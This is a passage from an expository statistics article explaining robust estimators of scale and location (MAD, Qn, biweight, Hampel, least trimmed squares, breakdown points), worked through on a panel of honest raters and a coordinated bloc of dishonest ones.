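In words, Sn takes each rating's median distance from the ratings in the panel, and then the median of those medians. Qn sorts the distances between all pairs and picks one about a quarter of the way up:

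Qn = 2.2219 × the h(h − 1)/2-th smallest |xᵢ − xⱼ|, where h is n/2 + 1, rounded down.

For small panels, Qn also needs a correction factor, which is 0.669 for eight ratings and 0.759 for twelve.

The main advantage of Sn and Qn over the MAD is efficiency. CRAN's *Introduction to robscale*, the guide to an R package, lists efficiencies on normal data, relative to the standard deviation, of 36.7% for the MAD, 58.2% for Sn and 82.3% for Qn. All three have a breakdown point of 50%.

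The last column of the table gives the Huber location estimate computed with each scale, using k = 1.5 for Proposal 2 and k = 1.345 for the others. The breakdown points are for large panels.

| Scale estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Honest eight | Far / near bloc | Huber estimate, far / near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0% | 100% | 5.3 | 25.2 / 13.3 | 53.7 / 62.0 |
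| IQR | 25% | 37% | 5.2 | 38.5 / 20.0 | 53.7 / 62.0 |
| MAD | 50% | 37% | 5.2 | 10.4 / 10.4 | 63.3 / 63.3 |
| M-scale, δ = 1.04 | 50% | 51% | 5.0 | 11.7 / 11.7 | 62.5 / 62.5 |
| Proposal 2, k = 1.5 | 26% | 73% | 6.0 | 28.6 / 15.0 | 53.7 / 62.0 |
| Sn | 50% | 58% | 6.0 | 10.7 / 10.7 | 63.1 / 63.1 |
| Qn | 50% | 82% | 5.9 | 10.1 / 10.1 | 63.4 / 63.4 |

Qn is far more efficient than the MAD but improves the location estimate by only 0.1 points. The improvement is small because Huber's estimator is not very sensitive to k. With eight honest raters, the MAD is typically wrong by about 40%. An error of that size has the same effect as using a k between about 0.8 and 1.9, where Huber's estimator is 87% to 99% efficient on clean data. A bloc causes a systematic error that does more damage, and all four estimators with a 50% breakdown point share it.

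### When most raters agree exactly

With five-point ratings, the estimate of spread can also be too small. Suppose ten raters score an item 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 3, 3 and 1. The median is 4 and six of the ten distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero. Huber's method divides by this estimate, so it cannot run. This happens whenever more than half the raters give the same score, which is common when an item is easy to judge.

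Using the median instead gives 4, which is defensible for one item. But an answer with six 4s and four 5s would then get the same score as one with six 4s and four 1s, and a study that ranks many answers would have many ties.

Qn does not help, because it is zero whenever the MAD is. For ten ratings, Qn is based on the 15th smallest distance between pairs. If six of the ten raters agree, they form 15 pairs with no distance between them, so Qn is zero. Qn can also be zero when the MAD is not. If five raters give 1 and five give 5, 20 pairs agree exactly, so Qn is zero even though the panel disagrees almost as much as possible and its MAD is 3.0. Qn is therefore a risky choice for data like the *IntelliAsk* marks, most of which were at one end of the scale or the other.

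The simplest remedy is to set a minimum scale. Rounding an opinion to the nearest whole number creates an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29, which makes 0.29 a reasonable floor. With that floor, the Huber estimate for the ten raters is 3.87. A floor of 0.1 would give 3.96, and a floor of 1 would give 3.74. Because the choice affects the result, the floor should be the same for every item and fixed before anyone sees the scores.

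*Breakdown and groups* proposes a modified MAD that adapts to ties. It is the smallest distance λ for which at least (1 + Δ)/2 of the ratings are within λ of the median, where Δ is the largest share of the panel on any one score in that range. For the ten raters, λ = 0 covers 60% of the ratings, below the required 80%, while λ = 1 covers 90%, so the modified MAD is 1. It can only be zero if all the ratings are identical. The user doesn't have to choose a floor, but on a five-point scale the modified MAD moves in coarse steps.

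### Borrowing the scale from other items

A study that collects ratings of thousands of answers can estimate one scale from all the ratings. This prevents a zero scale on answers where most raters agree. It also helps against a bloc that attacks only a few answers, because the bloc barely affects the pooled scale. If the pooled scale were 5.2, the Huber estimate for the example panel would move from 63.3 back to 66.0.

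Pooling each rating's distance from its own item's median doesn't work well for small panels. In a panel of three, one rating is the median, so a third of all distances are zero before any real agreement comes in. With normal ratings and no outliers, a MAD computed from these pooled distances comes out at only 0.47 of the true scale. Distances between two raters of the same item avoid the problem, because they need no centre:

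pooled scale = 1.048 × median of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of raters who scored the same item.

This works even with two raters per item. The estimate becomes zero only if half of all such pairs agree exactly. If items are alike, that requires about 71% of raters to give the same score. The estimate breaks down if half the pairs include a bad rating, which happens when 29% of ratings across the whole study are bad.

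A pooled scale fits some items poorly because honest raters disagree more about some items than others. The scale is too small for a contested item, so the estimator treats sincere minority ratings as outliers and caps their influence at too small a deviation. It is too large for an item with an obvious answer, so careless ratings count for more than they should. Pooling separately within groups of similar items, such as factual questions or political questions, reduces both errors.

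### Harsh, lenient and compressed raters

Part of the spread among honest raters comes from how they use the slider. One person's scores may average 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's may average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. If they give the same answer 65 and 85, they are 20 points apart, yet both consider it one standard deviation better than usual. Standardising replaces each score x by

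z = (x − m)/s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's own scores.

Removing lasting differences in raters' harshness can make robust aggregation work better. A distant bloc shifts the median or the Huber estimate in proportion to the scale of the honest ratings. If differences in harshness account for half of the variance among honest raters, removing them reduces both that scale and the bloc's effect by 29%.

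However, a rater's mean also depends on which answers they happened to see. If one rater's scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of five scores has a standard error of 6.7 points, more than the whole honest spread in the example panel. If harshness differs between raters with a standard deviation of 4 points, subtracting each rater's mean adds more error than it removes until everyone has scored about 14 answers. It is safer to subtract only part of the difference. With these figures, the best share to subtract after J answers is roughly J/(J + 14), which is 26% after five answers and 88% after 100.

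More data won't help if answers are not assigned to raters at random. A rater who scored only a weak model's answers will look harsh, and standardising will raise that model's scores towards other models' scores. Standardising can also erase a real difference in judgement. Subtracting each rater's mean would remove the gap in harm scores between the more and less consistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, whichever group was right.

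Dividing by s is riskier than subtracting m. If a rater gives nine answers 70 and the tenth 72, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the 72 gets a standardised score of 2.8, the highest possible with ten scores. A dishonest rater can exploit this by giving nineteen answers 70 and the target 69. The target's standardised score is then −4.2, which becomes 64 points below average if the study converts scores back to a scale with a standard deviation of 15. The original score of 69 would have passed any outlier test. Setting a minimum for s limits this effect. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers rate videos, rescales its contributors' scores with a method that limits how much any one contributor can affect the result.

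## 1972 onwards: estimators that reject distant ratings

Huber's estimator limits the influence of a distant rating but never removes it. Four ratings of 20 move the example panel's estimate as far as four ratings of 59 would, although a rating of 20 is 50 points below the honest centre and much more likely to be wrong. A redescending estimator is an M-estimator whose score function ψ rises near the centre, as Huber's does, and then falls back towards zero, so a rating loses influence as it becomes less plausible. The case for this design came largely from a comparison of estimators at Princeton University in 1970 and 1971.

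### The Princeton study

Bickel, Hampel and Huber spent that academic year at Princeton with Tukey, and just before Christmas David Andrews proposed a joint project. Huber (2002) recalls in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that most of them were more interested in harder problems, but only a narrow study could succeed by early June, so they took the simplest case, estimating a single centre. *Robust Estimates of Location* (Andrews, Hampel and colleagues, 1972) reports results for about 68 estimators in some 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. Most samples had 20 values, and some had 5, 10 or 40.

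They drew most of their errors as a ratio Y/Z, where Y is a normal variable and Z is an independent positive one. If Z is constant, the errors are normal. If Z is occasionally one third of its usual value, a few errors come from a curve three times as wide. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, very large errors are common. According to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), Tukey called this last case as unrealistic as the normal curve, but in the opposite direction. The ratio also made the simulation more precise. The estimator receives only Y/Z, but whoever runs the simulation also knows Z and can use it to remove much of the chance variation, which could otherwise easily have exceeded the differences between estimators.

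The study used only symmetric error distributions, so it compared how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. It did not test what happens when all the bad values lie on one side, as a bloc's ratings do.

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, summarised the results. Estimators that pull outliers in towards the rest of the data, such as Huber's, did well, but when very distant outliers were possible, they were needlessly imprecise compared with M-estimators that eventually give such values no weight. For Cauchy errors, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean, the large-sample variance of Tukey's redescending estimator, the biweight, is about a fifth lower than that of Huber's, using the usual constants and the MAD as the scale.

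The study had left out the older practice of discarding outliers by a fixed rule and averaging the rest, which Bickel, Hampel and Huber added in a 1972 follow-up. These rules did about as well as the best redescending estimators when the bad values were far from the others. They did considerably worse when the distribution had somewhat more values in its flanks than a normal curve, which made good and bad values hard to tell apart. A fixed rule gives a value full weight up to the cut-off and none beyond it, so a small change in one rating can make the estimate jump. A redescending estimator reduces the weight gradually.

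Hampel illustrated this with a classic set of ten measurements of how much longer patients slept on one drug than on another. Nine of the differences are between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58. Dropping the 4.6 lowers it to 1.24, while Hampel's redescending estimator gives 1.29. At that estimate, the 4.6 keeps about 7% of its full weight.

Hampel also collected estimates of how often such errors occur. A spot check of medical data at one clinic found 8–12% gross errors. In a study of earthquake readings, 5% were certainly gross errors and another 2% were suspected. He concluded that it was normal for 5–10% of values to be wrong. A bloc that supplies a third of the ratings is far above that range.

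### Five functions

Hampel's function has three constants, a, b and c. As before, u is a rating's distance from the estimate in units of scale.

- For |u| ≤ a, ψ(u) = u and the weight is 1.
- For a < |u| ≤ b, ψ(u) is a or −a, and the weight is a/|u|.
- For b < |u| ≤ c, ψ falls in a straight line to zero. Its size is a(c − |u|)/(c − b), and the weight is this divided by |u|.
- For |u| > c, both ψ and the weight are zero.

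The distance c is the rejection point, beyond which a rating has no effect on the estimate. Hampel suggested setting the three constants to 2.5, 4.5 and 9.5 times the median distance from the median, or 1.69, 3.04 and 6.41 scaled MADs.

Four other functions need only one constant each. Andrews used part of a sine wave, Tukey introduced the biweight shortly after the study, and Roy Welsch's function followed later in the 1970s. The fourth is the Cauchy loss, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate when errors follow a Cauchy distribution.

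| Function | Score ψ(u) | Weight | Usual c | Rejection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews's sine | c sin(u/c), then 0 | sin(u/c)/(u/c), then 0 | 1.339 | πc = 4.21 |
| Tukey's biweight | u(1 − (u/c)²)², then 0 | (1 − (u/c)²)², then 0 | 4.685 | c = 4.685 |
| Welsch | u exp(−(u/c)²) | exp(−(u/c)²) | 2.985 | None |
| Cauchy | u/(1 + (u/c)²) | 1/(1 + (u/c)²) | 2.385 | None |

These constants give 95% efficiency on normal data, and Hampel's three constants give about the same. The "bi" in "biweight" refers to the outer square in the weight, which lets the curve reach zero without a corner. Kafadar gives 4 to 6 as the usual range for the biweight's constant.

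Welsch's weight never quite reaches zero, but at ten scale units it is only about 0.001%, so in practice the function rejects distant ratings. The Cauchy weight at the same distance is still 5%. Welsch's loss levels off, as Hampel's, Andrews's and Tukey's do, so moving a distant rating further away adds almost nothing to the total loss. The Cauchy loss, (c²/2) log(1 + (u/c)²), keeps growing, though very slowly. None of the five losses is convex, so the total loss can have several local minima, and the starting value may determine which one the algorithm finds.

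Tukey's and Andrews's functions fall more steeply than Hampel's, which can make an estimate less precise. The variance formula for M-estimators divides by the square of ψ's average slope, so ratings at distances where ψ is falling reduce that average and raise the variance. The slope of Tukey's biweight reaches −0.8, at 3.6 scale units, while the falling part of Hampel's function has a slope of −0.5. Huber considers the biweight too steep for this reason. He thinks it became popular because it looks smoother and simpler, though he acknowledges that users may never notice the flaw. Kafadar, however, describes it as highly efficient in many settings, including control charts for monitoring manufacturing quality.

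### The far bloc, step by step

Redescending estimators use the same reweighting algorithm as Huber's estimator, with different weights. For the far-bloc panel, the biweight starts from the median, 67, and keeps the scale fixed at the panel's MAD, 10.38.

1. The rejection point is 4.685 × 10.38 = 48.6 points.
2. The bloc's ratings are 47 points from the median, just inside the rejection point. Each gets a weight of (1 − (47/48.6)²)² = 0.004.
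3. The honest ratings get weights between 0.88 and 1.00. The 79 has the lowest, because it is the furthest of the eight from 67.
4. The weighted average of all twelve ratings is 70.2.
5. The bloc is now 50.2 points from the estimate, so its weight falls to zero. The next two averages both round to 70.5, and the estimate settles there.

The final estimate equals the mean of the honest ratings. The next table compares the functions on this panel, with the bloc's weight taken from the last column of estimates.

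| Function | Steepest slope in the fall | Estimate with honest scale, 5.19 | Estimate with panel MAD, 10.38 | Final weight of each bloc rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | No fall | 66.0 | 63.3 | 0.32 |
| Cauchy | −0.13 | 68.3 | 64.3 | 0.24 |
| Hampel | −0.50 | 70.5 | 65.2 | 0.24 |
| Welsch | −0.45 | 70.5 | 68.2 | 0.09 |
| Biweight | −0.80 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 0 |
| Andrews's sine | −1.00 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 0 |

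If the honest scale were known, every function except Huber's and the Cauchy would remove the bloc's effect. But the MAD is twice the honest scale, so using it doubles the distance at which a function rejects a rating. Hampel's rejection point rises to 66.5 points, which makes his estimate worse than the plain median of 67. The steep fall that Huber criticised helps here.

The biweight succeeds narrowly, and its success depends on the bloc's ratings starting only 1.6 points inside the rejection point. With c = 5, the estimate is still 70.4. With c = 6, also within Kafadar's usual range, the rejection point is 62.3 points, the bloc keeps a fifth of its weight and the estimate is 65.1. The near bloc, at 45, is only 22 points from the median, so even the usual constant leaves it with most of its weight.

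According to Huber, Tukey thought it mattered little which robust method people used, as long as they used one. He recommended routinely running a classical method alongside it and thinking hard when the two disagreed. On the far-bloc panel, the mean is 53.7 and the biweight estimate is 70.5, so an analyst following this advice would look at the individual ratings.

### Do more ratings help?

A larger panel does not remove the bias that a bloc causes in the median or Huber's estimator, as Klooster and Nielsen proved. They also asked whether redescending estimators do better. In their model a fixed share of the ratings is good, and the rest can be outliers of any kind. The biweight's estimate stays within bounds if the share of good ratings is greater than

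1/(2 − r),

where r is the average loss of a good rating divided by the largest possible loss. For normal ratings, the correct scale and c = 4.685, r is about 0.12. The biweight can then tolerate up to 47% outliers, compared with 50% for the median and Huber's estimator.

A bounded estimate can still be wrong, so Klooster and Nielsen add a condition that the outliers move ever further from the centre as the sample grows. Every outlier then eventually passes the rejection point, beyond which its loss is constant. A constant does not affect where the total loss is lowest, so only the good ratings determine the estimate. The biweight therefore converges to the true centre, even when the scale estimate converges to the wrong value. With the correct scale, it is also 95% as efficient as the mean of the good ratings alone.

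A valid error margin still requires the correct scale, which neither the MAD nor the interquartile range provides when the data are contaminated. Klooster and Nielsen call it an open problem to find robust M-estimators with simple, valid inference when a fixed share of the data is contaminated.

The condition that outliers move away is a poor fit for a bloc of coordinated raters. Its members can give the same plausible score in every panel, however large. If that score is inside the rejection point, collecting more ratings won't move it outside.

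### The simulations

Klooster and Nielsen tested the estimators on six kinds of data, with samples of 25, 100 and 400 values and 100,000 repetitions each. Two kinds had no contamination, and one had a single outlier. All the estimators had almost no bias on uncontaminated data, and with one outlier their biases shrank as the sample grew.

In the other three kinds, 20% of the values were outliers, all with the same value, slightly above the largest good one, so they were in effect a bloc. The table shows the biases when the good values were normal, in units of the good values' scale. The outliers were 1 unit above the largest good value in the first three rows and 3 units above it in the last three. Their average distances from the true centre follow from the bias of the mean. In each pair of biases, the first is for a known scale and the second for a scale estimated with the MAD.

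| Distance of outliers | Sample size | Median | Huber | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 25 | 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.48 |
| 3.4 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| 3.9 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.51 |
| 4.9 | 25 | 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.01 / 0.31 |
| 5.4 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.20 |
| 5.9 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.09 |

When the scale is known, the biweight rejects anything more than 4.685 units from the estimate. The outliers in the last three rows are farther away than that, so the biweight's bias almost disappears. When the MAD estimates the scale and 20% of the data are outliers on one side, the MAD approaches about 1.38 times the honest scale. This moves the rejection point out to 6.5 units, so the same outliers keep some weight. Their influence shrinks as the sample grows, but only because they are always 3 units above the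 largest normal value, which tends to be higher among 320 values than among 20.

With the nearer outliers and an estimated scale, the biweight does no better than Huber's estimator, and both do worse than the median. The biweight pulls about as hard as Huber's estimator toward these outliers because they fall at the peak of its ψ. That peak is 2.1 scale units from the estimate, where the pull is 1.34, almost exactly Huber's cap of 1.345. In samples of 100, the outliers are about 2.9 units from the biased estimate on the honest ratings' scale, or 2.1 units on the inflated scale.

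In this setting, the biweight's bias shrinks very slowly as data is added. In extra simulations, it was still 0.46 with 1,600 values and 0.39 with 6,400. The outliers would pass the inflated rejection point only if the largest good value were about 5.5 units from the centre, which takes tens of millions of normally distributed values.

In the third contaminated case, the good values came from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the largest good value and the outliers were both further out. With an estimated scale, the biweight's bias fell from 0.36 with 25 values to 0.10 with 100 and 0.003 with 400, while the bias of Huber's estimator stayed at about 0.63. The biweight therefore works well when outliers are extreme, but the median is safer when they may be only moderately far out.

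### When the scale is too small

An overestimated scale gives outliers too much weight, but an underestimated one can be worse. Klooster and Nielsen fixed the scale at different multiples of its true value, with 40% of the ratings in a cluster 3 units above the largest good one. In samples of 100, the biweight had no bias when the scale was between 0.65 and 1.2 times the true value. Its estimate moved towards the mean at larger scales and settled on the outliers at smaller ones, where its bias equalled their full distance from the centre.

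This happens because a bloc's ratings are identical, while honest ratings vary. If the rejection distance is short, no single estimate is within that distance of most honest ratings, but an estimate at the bloc's score fits the whole bloc with zero loss. For large samples with 40% outliers, the theoretical limit is about half the true scale. The median cannot fail in this way, and neither can Huber's estimator, which approaches the median as the scale shrinks.

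The MAD errs in the other direction. When 40% of the ratings are far away on one side, the MAD in large samples is about 2.9 times the scale of the honest ratings, well above the range in which the biweight had no bias. A scale borrowed from other items avoids this error but can be too small for a contested item. A useful check for a redescending estimator is therefore to see whether doubling the borrowed scale changes the answer.

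### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares (LTS), which is not an M-estimator, did best in these simulations. Rousseeuw introduced it in 1984. The user must specify how many ratings, h, are good. LTS then finds the h ratings with the smallest sum of squared distances from their own mean, and reports that mean. It needs no starting value or separate estimate of scale. An exact search is easy for a single set of ratings, because the best h ratings are always adjacent when sorted.

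With 20% outliers and h set correctly, the largest bias of LTS for normal data was 0.06, in samples of 25 with the nearer outliers. Klooster and Nielsen also estimated h from the data by checking how closely the retained values resembled a normal sample. With h estimated this way, the largest bias for normal data was 0.02, compared with 0.52 for the biweight with an estimated scale. When the good values were heavy-tailed, the largest bias was 0.04 for LTS and 0.36 for the biweight.

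On the example panel with h = 8, LTS picks out the eight honest ratings and gives 70.5 for either bloc. But the result depends on h:

| Assumed number of good ratings | LTS estimate with the far bloc |
|---|---|
| 7 | 69.3 or 71.7 (a tie) |
| 8 | 70.5 |
| 9 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 60.4 |

Assuming one good rating too many moves the LTS estimate by 5.6 points, because LTS must then include a bloc member at full weight. Assuming one too few moves it by only 1.2 points. In that case, dropping the 62 ties with dropping the 79, and a slight change to either rating would decide which one LTS drops. The estimate can therefore jump, as it can with the older rejection rules.

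A cautious choice of h also reduces precision when there are no bad raters. With h at about half the sample, LTS is only about 7% efficient on clean normal data, so it needs 100 ratings to be as precise as the mean of seven. Klooster and Nielsen point out that LTS requires estimating the share of good ratings instead of the scale. They think this is easier, but had not yet proved that LTS keeps its ideal properties when h is estimated. Their normality check also needs more data than a panel of five or twelve people provides. LTS is most attractive when a study has outside evidence about the share of bad raters, such as the results of attention checks.

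### Welsch weights for group decisions

Redescending weights can also combine judgements that consist of several numbers. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei, 2023) applies Welsch's function to groups choosing between options by several criteria, such as price and safety. Each decision-maker divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria. Only the ratios between these weights matter, so the method takes the logarithm of every ratio and measures how far each person's logarithms are from the group's. It then alternates between computing a Welsch weight for each person and updating the group's average, as the reweighting algorithm does for single scores.

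Their example has five decision-makers and four criteria. All but the third decision-maker weight the criteria at roughly 0.22, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.05. The third weights them at 0.36, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.22. The usual method, a geometric mean rescaled to add up to 1, gives group weights of 0.260, 0.405, 0.269 and 0.066. Welsch weighting gives 0.225, 0.410, 0.319 and 0.046, and the third decision-maker has practically no influence.

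Mohammadi and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the tuning constant σ, which serves the same purpose as c. The standard Welsch weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is a person's distance from the group. With this formula, the third person's weight is less than a millionth of the others' if σ = 1, and about two thirds of theirs if σ = 5. They suggest recalculating σ in each round from the sum of everyone's squared distances, but this makes σ vulnerable to masking, as the standard deviation is. At the group weights they report, the third person accounts for about 98% of that sum.

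The third person may also have good reasons for caring more about the fourth criterion. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the geometric mean when every member must have an equal say, and prefer their Welsch weights when the group wants the majority's view. They suggest that a facilitator could also use the weights to see whose priorities differ and discuss the reasons before combining anything.

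## 1984 to 2005: why a coordinated group is harder than scattered outliers

A redescending estimator gives very distant ratings almost no weight, but they can still control the estimate if enough of them agree. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, worked out how many it takes.

### Counting the ratings needed

Suppose the loss levels off, as the biweight's does, and rescale it so that its maximum is 1. The biweight's loss is then

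ρ(u) = 1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³ for |u| ≤ c, and 1 beyond.

Let A be the smallest total loss that any centre t can achieve on the n honest ratings:

A = minimum over t of Σρ((xᵢ − t)/s).

A is close to zero when the honest ratings are tightly packed compared with the rejection distance, and close to n when they are widely spread. Huber's formula is

breakdown point = (1 − A/n) / (2 − A/n).

Huber's formula follows from comparing two possible estimates. Add m bad ratings to the n honest ones, all with the same very distant score. If the estimate stays at the honest centre, the honest ratings contribute a loss of A and each bad rating contributes 1, for a total of A + m. If the estimate moves to the bad score, the bad ratings contribute nothing and each honest rating contributes 1, for a total of n. The bad score has the lower total once m exceeds n − A. At that point the bad ratings' share of the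 panel is (n − A)/(2n − A), and dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives the formula.

For the eight honest ratings in the example panel, the biweight with c = 4.685 and the honest scale of 5.19 has a rejection distance of 24.3 points. The best centre is 70.5.

| Honest ratings | Distance from 70.5 | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 71 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 68, 73 | 2.5 | 0.031 |
| 66, 75 | 4.5 | 0.099 |
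| 62, 79 | 8.5 | 0.324 |

The losses add up to A = 0.91, so A/n is 0.114 and the breakdown point is 0.886/1.886, or 47%. The same formula gives Klooster and Nielsen's limit of 47% for large normal samples.

The eight honest ratings together count for as much as 7.09 identical ratings. If the far bloc had seven members, the biweight estimate with this scale would still be 70.5, while the median would be 62. With an eighth member, the biweight estimate would fall to 20 and the median to 41.

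Huber also found that the breakdown point is one half if the loss grows without limit with distance, even when ψ falls back to zero, as with the Cauchy loss. The farther away a bloc is, the more loss each honest rating adds if the estimate moves there, so the estimate always stays with the larger group. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) extends this result to Bayesian-style methods, which give every possible centre a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss. If the loss levels off, these weights never drop below a fixed minimum, however distant the centre. Their total is then infinite on an unlimited scale, so the method is undefined unless prior information rules out distant centres.

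### A high breakdown point with a poor estimate

By this measure the Cauchy loss is better than the biweight, at 50% against 47%. But with the far bloc and the panel's own MAD, the Cauchy estimate was 64.3 and the biweight estimate was 70.5. Changing the biweight's tuning constant produces the same conflict. The next table keeps the scale at 5.19 and gives the estimate with the lowest total loss for each bloc of four.

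| c | Rejection distance in points | A | Breakdown point | Estimate, far bloc | Estimate, near bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 6.21 | 18.3% | 20 | 45 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.12 | 26.5% | 20 | 45 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 3.20 | 37.5% | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 4.685 | 24.3 | 0.91 | 47.0% | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 0.22 | 49.3% | 70.4 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 103.8 | 0.05 | 49.8% | 55.8 | 62.2 |

The breakdown point rises from each row of the table to the next, but the estimates improve and then get worse. With c = 20, the estimates are close to the means of 53.7 and 62.0. David Tyler called this pattern curious in his contribution to the *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005).

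The breakdown point only concerns bad ratings that can move away without limit. Widening the rejection distance reduces the loss of every honest rating, so A falls and the bloc needs more members to win. A bloc that keeps moving away will eventually pass any rejection distance and lose its influence. On a slider from 0 to 100, though, no rating can be more than 70.5 points below the honest centre. Once c exceeds 13.6, even a score of 0 is within the rejection distance, so the high breakdown point describes protection against ratings that the slider doesn't allow.

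Using the MAD as the scale raises the breakdown point in the same way, because a bloc inflates the MAD and so widens the rejection distance. In *On the finite sample breakdown points of redescending M-estimates of location*, Chen and Tyler (2004) proved a lower limit on the breakdown point that is close to 49% in many common cases. In 2002, Huber called uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritically using a method with one below 5%.

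### The highest peak of a smoothed histogram

A smoothed histogram makes it easier to see which group of ratings determines the aggregate. It is the sum of small bumps, one centered over each rating on the slider, so it is high where many ratings lie close together. Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate.

If each bump has the shape 1 − ρ, the height of the curve at t is proportional to

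Σ[1 − ρ((xᵢ − t)/s)] = n − Σρ((xᵢ − t)/s).

Since n is fixed, the curve is highest exactly where the total loss is lowest, so minimising a loss that levels off is the same as finding the highest peak. The tuning constant sets the width of the bumps. Tyler notes that Welsch's loss corresponds to bumps shaped like a normal curve. With the usual constant of 2.985, each bump has a standard deviation of 2.11 scale units. The estimate here is the location of the highest peak, although an algorithm that starts in the wrong place may stop at a lower one.

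Tyler illustrated the link with simulated data. He drew 80% of the values from a standard normal distribution and 20% from a tight group centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. He then smoothed the data using normal curves of three widths. With the narrowest curves, the highest peak was over the small group. With the middle width, it was near the centre of the majority, and with the widest, it was essentially at the mean of all the data.

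The width at which the small group loses its lead is easy to work out for large samples. Smoothing with bumps of standard deviation h turns a normal group of standard deviation v into one with variance v² + h², and the height of its peak is proportional to its share divided by the square root of that variance. The two peaks are equally high when

0.8/√(1 + h²) = 0.2/√(0.01 + h²),

which gives h = 0.24. Below that width, the 20% have the higher peak because their bumps pile up on almost the same spot, while those of the 80% are spread out. At h = 2 the highest peak is at 0.08, close to the majority's centre. At h = 5 it is at 0.79, most of the way to the overall mean of 1. Yet the breakdown point rises from 47% at h = 2 to 49.5% at h = 5.

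The members of a bloc can give exactly the same score, so their standard deviation can be zero. For a distant bloc that supplies a share e of the ratings, the same calculation shows that the bloc has the higher peak if h is less than

e/√(1 − 2e)

honest standard deviations. This limit is 0.26 for a bloc of 20%, 0.58 for one third and 0.89 for 40%, and it grows without bound as the bloc approaches half the panel. Welsch's usual width of 2.11 is enough for blocs of up to 47%. The danger comes when the scale estimate is much too small, or when an analyst narrows the bumps to reject more outliers.

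### Scattered ratings against a compact group

Tyler concluded more generally that only a relatively compact group of bad values can break down a redescending estimator. He argued that bad values more spread out than the good ones cannot do so even when they are the majority, although such a majority would break down the median or Huber's estimator.

Suppose twelve careless raters join the eight honest ones and give scores of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 55. They make up 60% of the panel. The mean is 44.7 and the median is 47.5, but the biweight with the honest scale gives 69.0 because the honest scores are close together and the careless ones are spread out. If all twelve had instead agreed on 27.5, the average of their scattered scores, the mean would still be 44.7 but the biweight would be 27.5.

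The bumps must not be too wide, because very wide bumps turn even scattered ratings into a broad peak whose height depends mainly on the number of ratings. If 60% of the values are bad and three times as spread out as the good ones, the bad group has the higher peak once the normal bumps are wider than 2.3 times the standard deviation of the good values. The scale must also come from outside the contaminated panel. With the twelve scattered ratings, the panel's MAD is 33.4, more than six times the scale of the honest ratings, and the biweight gives 45.1.

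Agreement among the outliers affects the median less than it affects a redescending estimator. The median is far off either way, at 47.5 or 27.5, while a redescending estimator can go from almost no error to complete failure when the outliers agree.

### The near bloc

A bloc can distort the result even without forming the highest peak. If its score is close enough to the honest ratings, its bumps merge with theirs, and the combined peak lies between the two groups.

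This happens with the near bloc when the biweight uses the panel's MAD, which sets the rejection distance at 48.6 points. At the starting value, the median of 67, each bloc rating has a weight of 0.63. The first reweighting lowers the estimate to 64.1, which is closer to the bloc, so the bloc's weight rises. The next estimates are 63.3 and 63.1, and they converge to 63.0, where each bloc rating has a weight of 0.74. The honest 79 has a weight of 0.80, so each bloc rating counts almost as much as one from a sincere but generous rater.

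| Method | Estimate with the near bloc | Distance from 70.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.0 | 8.5 |
| Biweight, panel MAD | 63.0 | 7.5 |
| Huber, panel MAD | 63.3 | 7.2 |
| Median | 67 | 3.5 |
| Biweight, honest scale | 70.5 | 0 |

With the honest scale, the rejection distance is 24.3 points. The bloc is 25.5 points from the honest centre, so the biweight rejects it by a margin of 1.2 points. With the same constant and the same twelve ratings, the biweight is therefore either exactly right or barely better than the mean, depending on the scale.

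The bloc's choice of score matters just as much. In each row of the next table, four members agree on a different score. Huber's estimator and the biweight use the panel's MAD. The median is 67 in every row.

| Bloc's score | Mean | Huber | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.0 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| 20 | 53.7 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| 40 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| 45 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
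| 50 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| 60 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 66.9 |

The bloc lowers the mean most by giving scores of 0, but those scores don't affect the biweight. The bloc lowers the biweight most by agreeing on a score of about 41.

A rating pulls hardest on the biweight estimate when it is 2.1 scale units away, or 21.7 points with a scale of 10.38. A bloc at 41 is that far below the estimate of 62.7, so it has the most pull there. Closer ratings have nearly full weight but are too near the estimate to move it as much, and ratings further out lose weight faster than they gain distance.

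At its peak, the bloc's pull on the biweight is about as strong as its pull on Huber's estimator. The biweight still does slightly worse because it also gives less weight to honest ratings on the other side, such as the 75 and the 79, which would otherwise pull the estimate back up.

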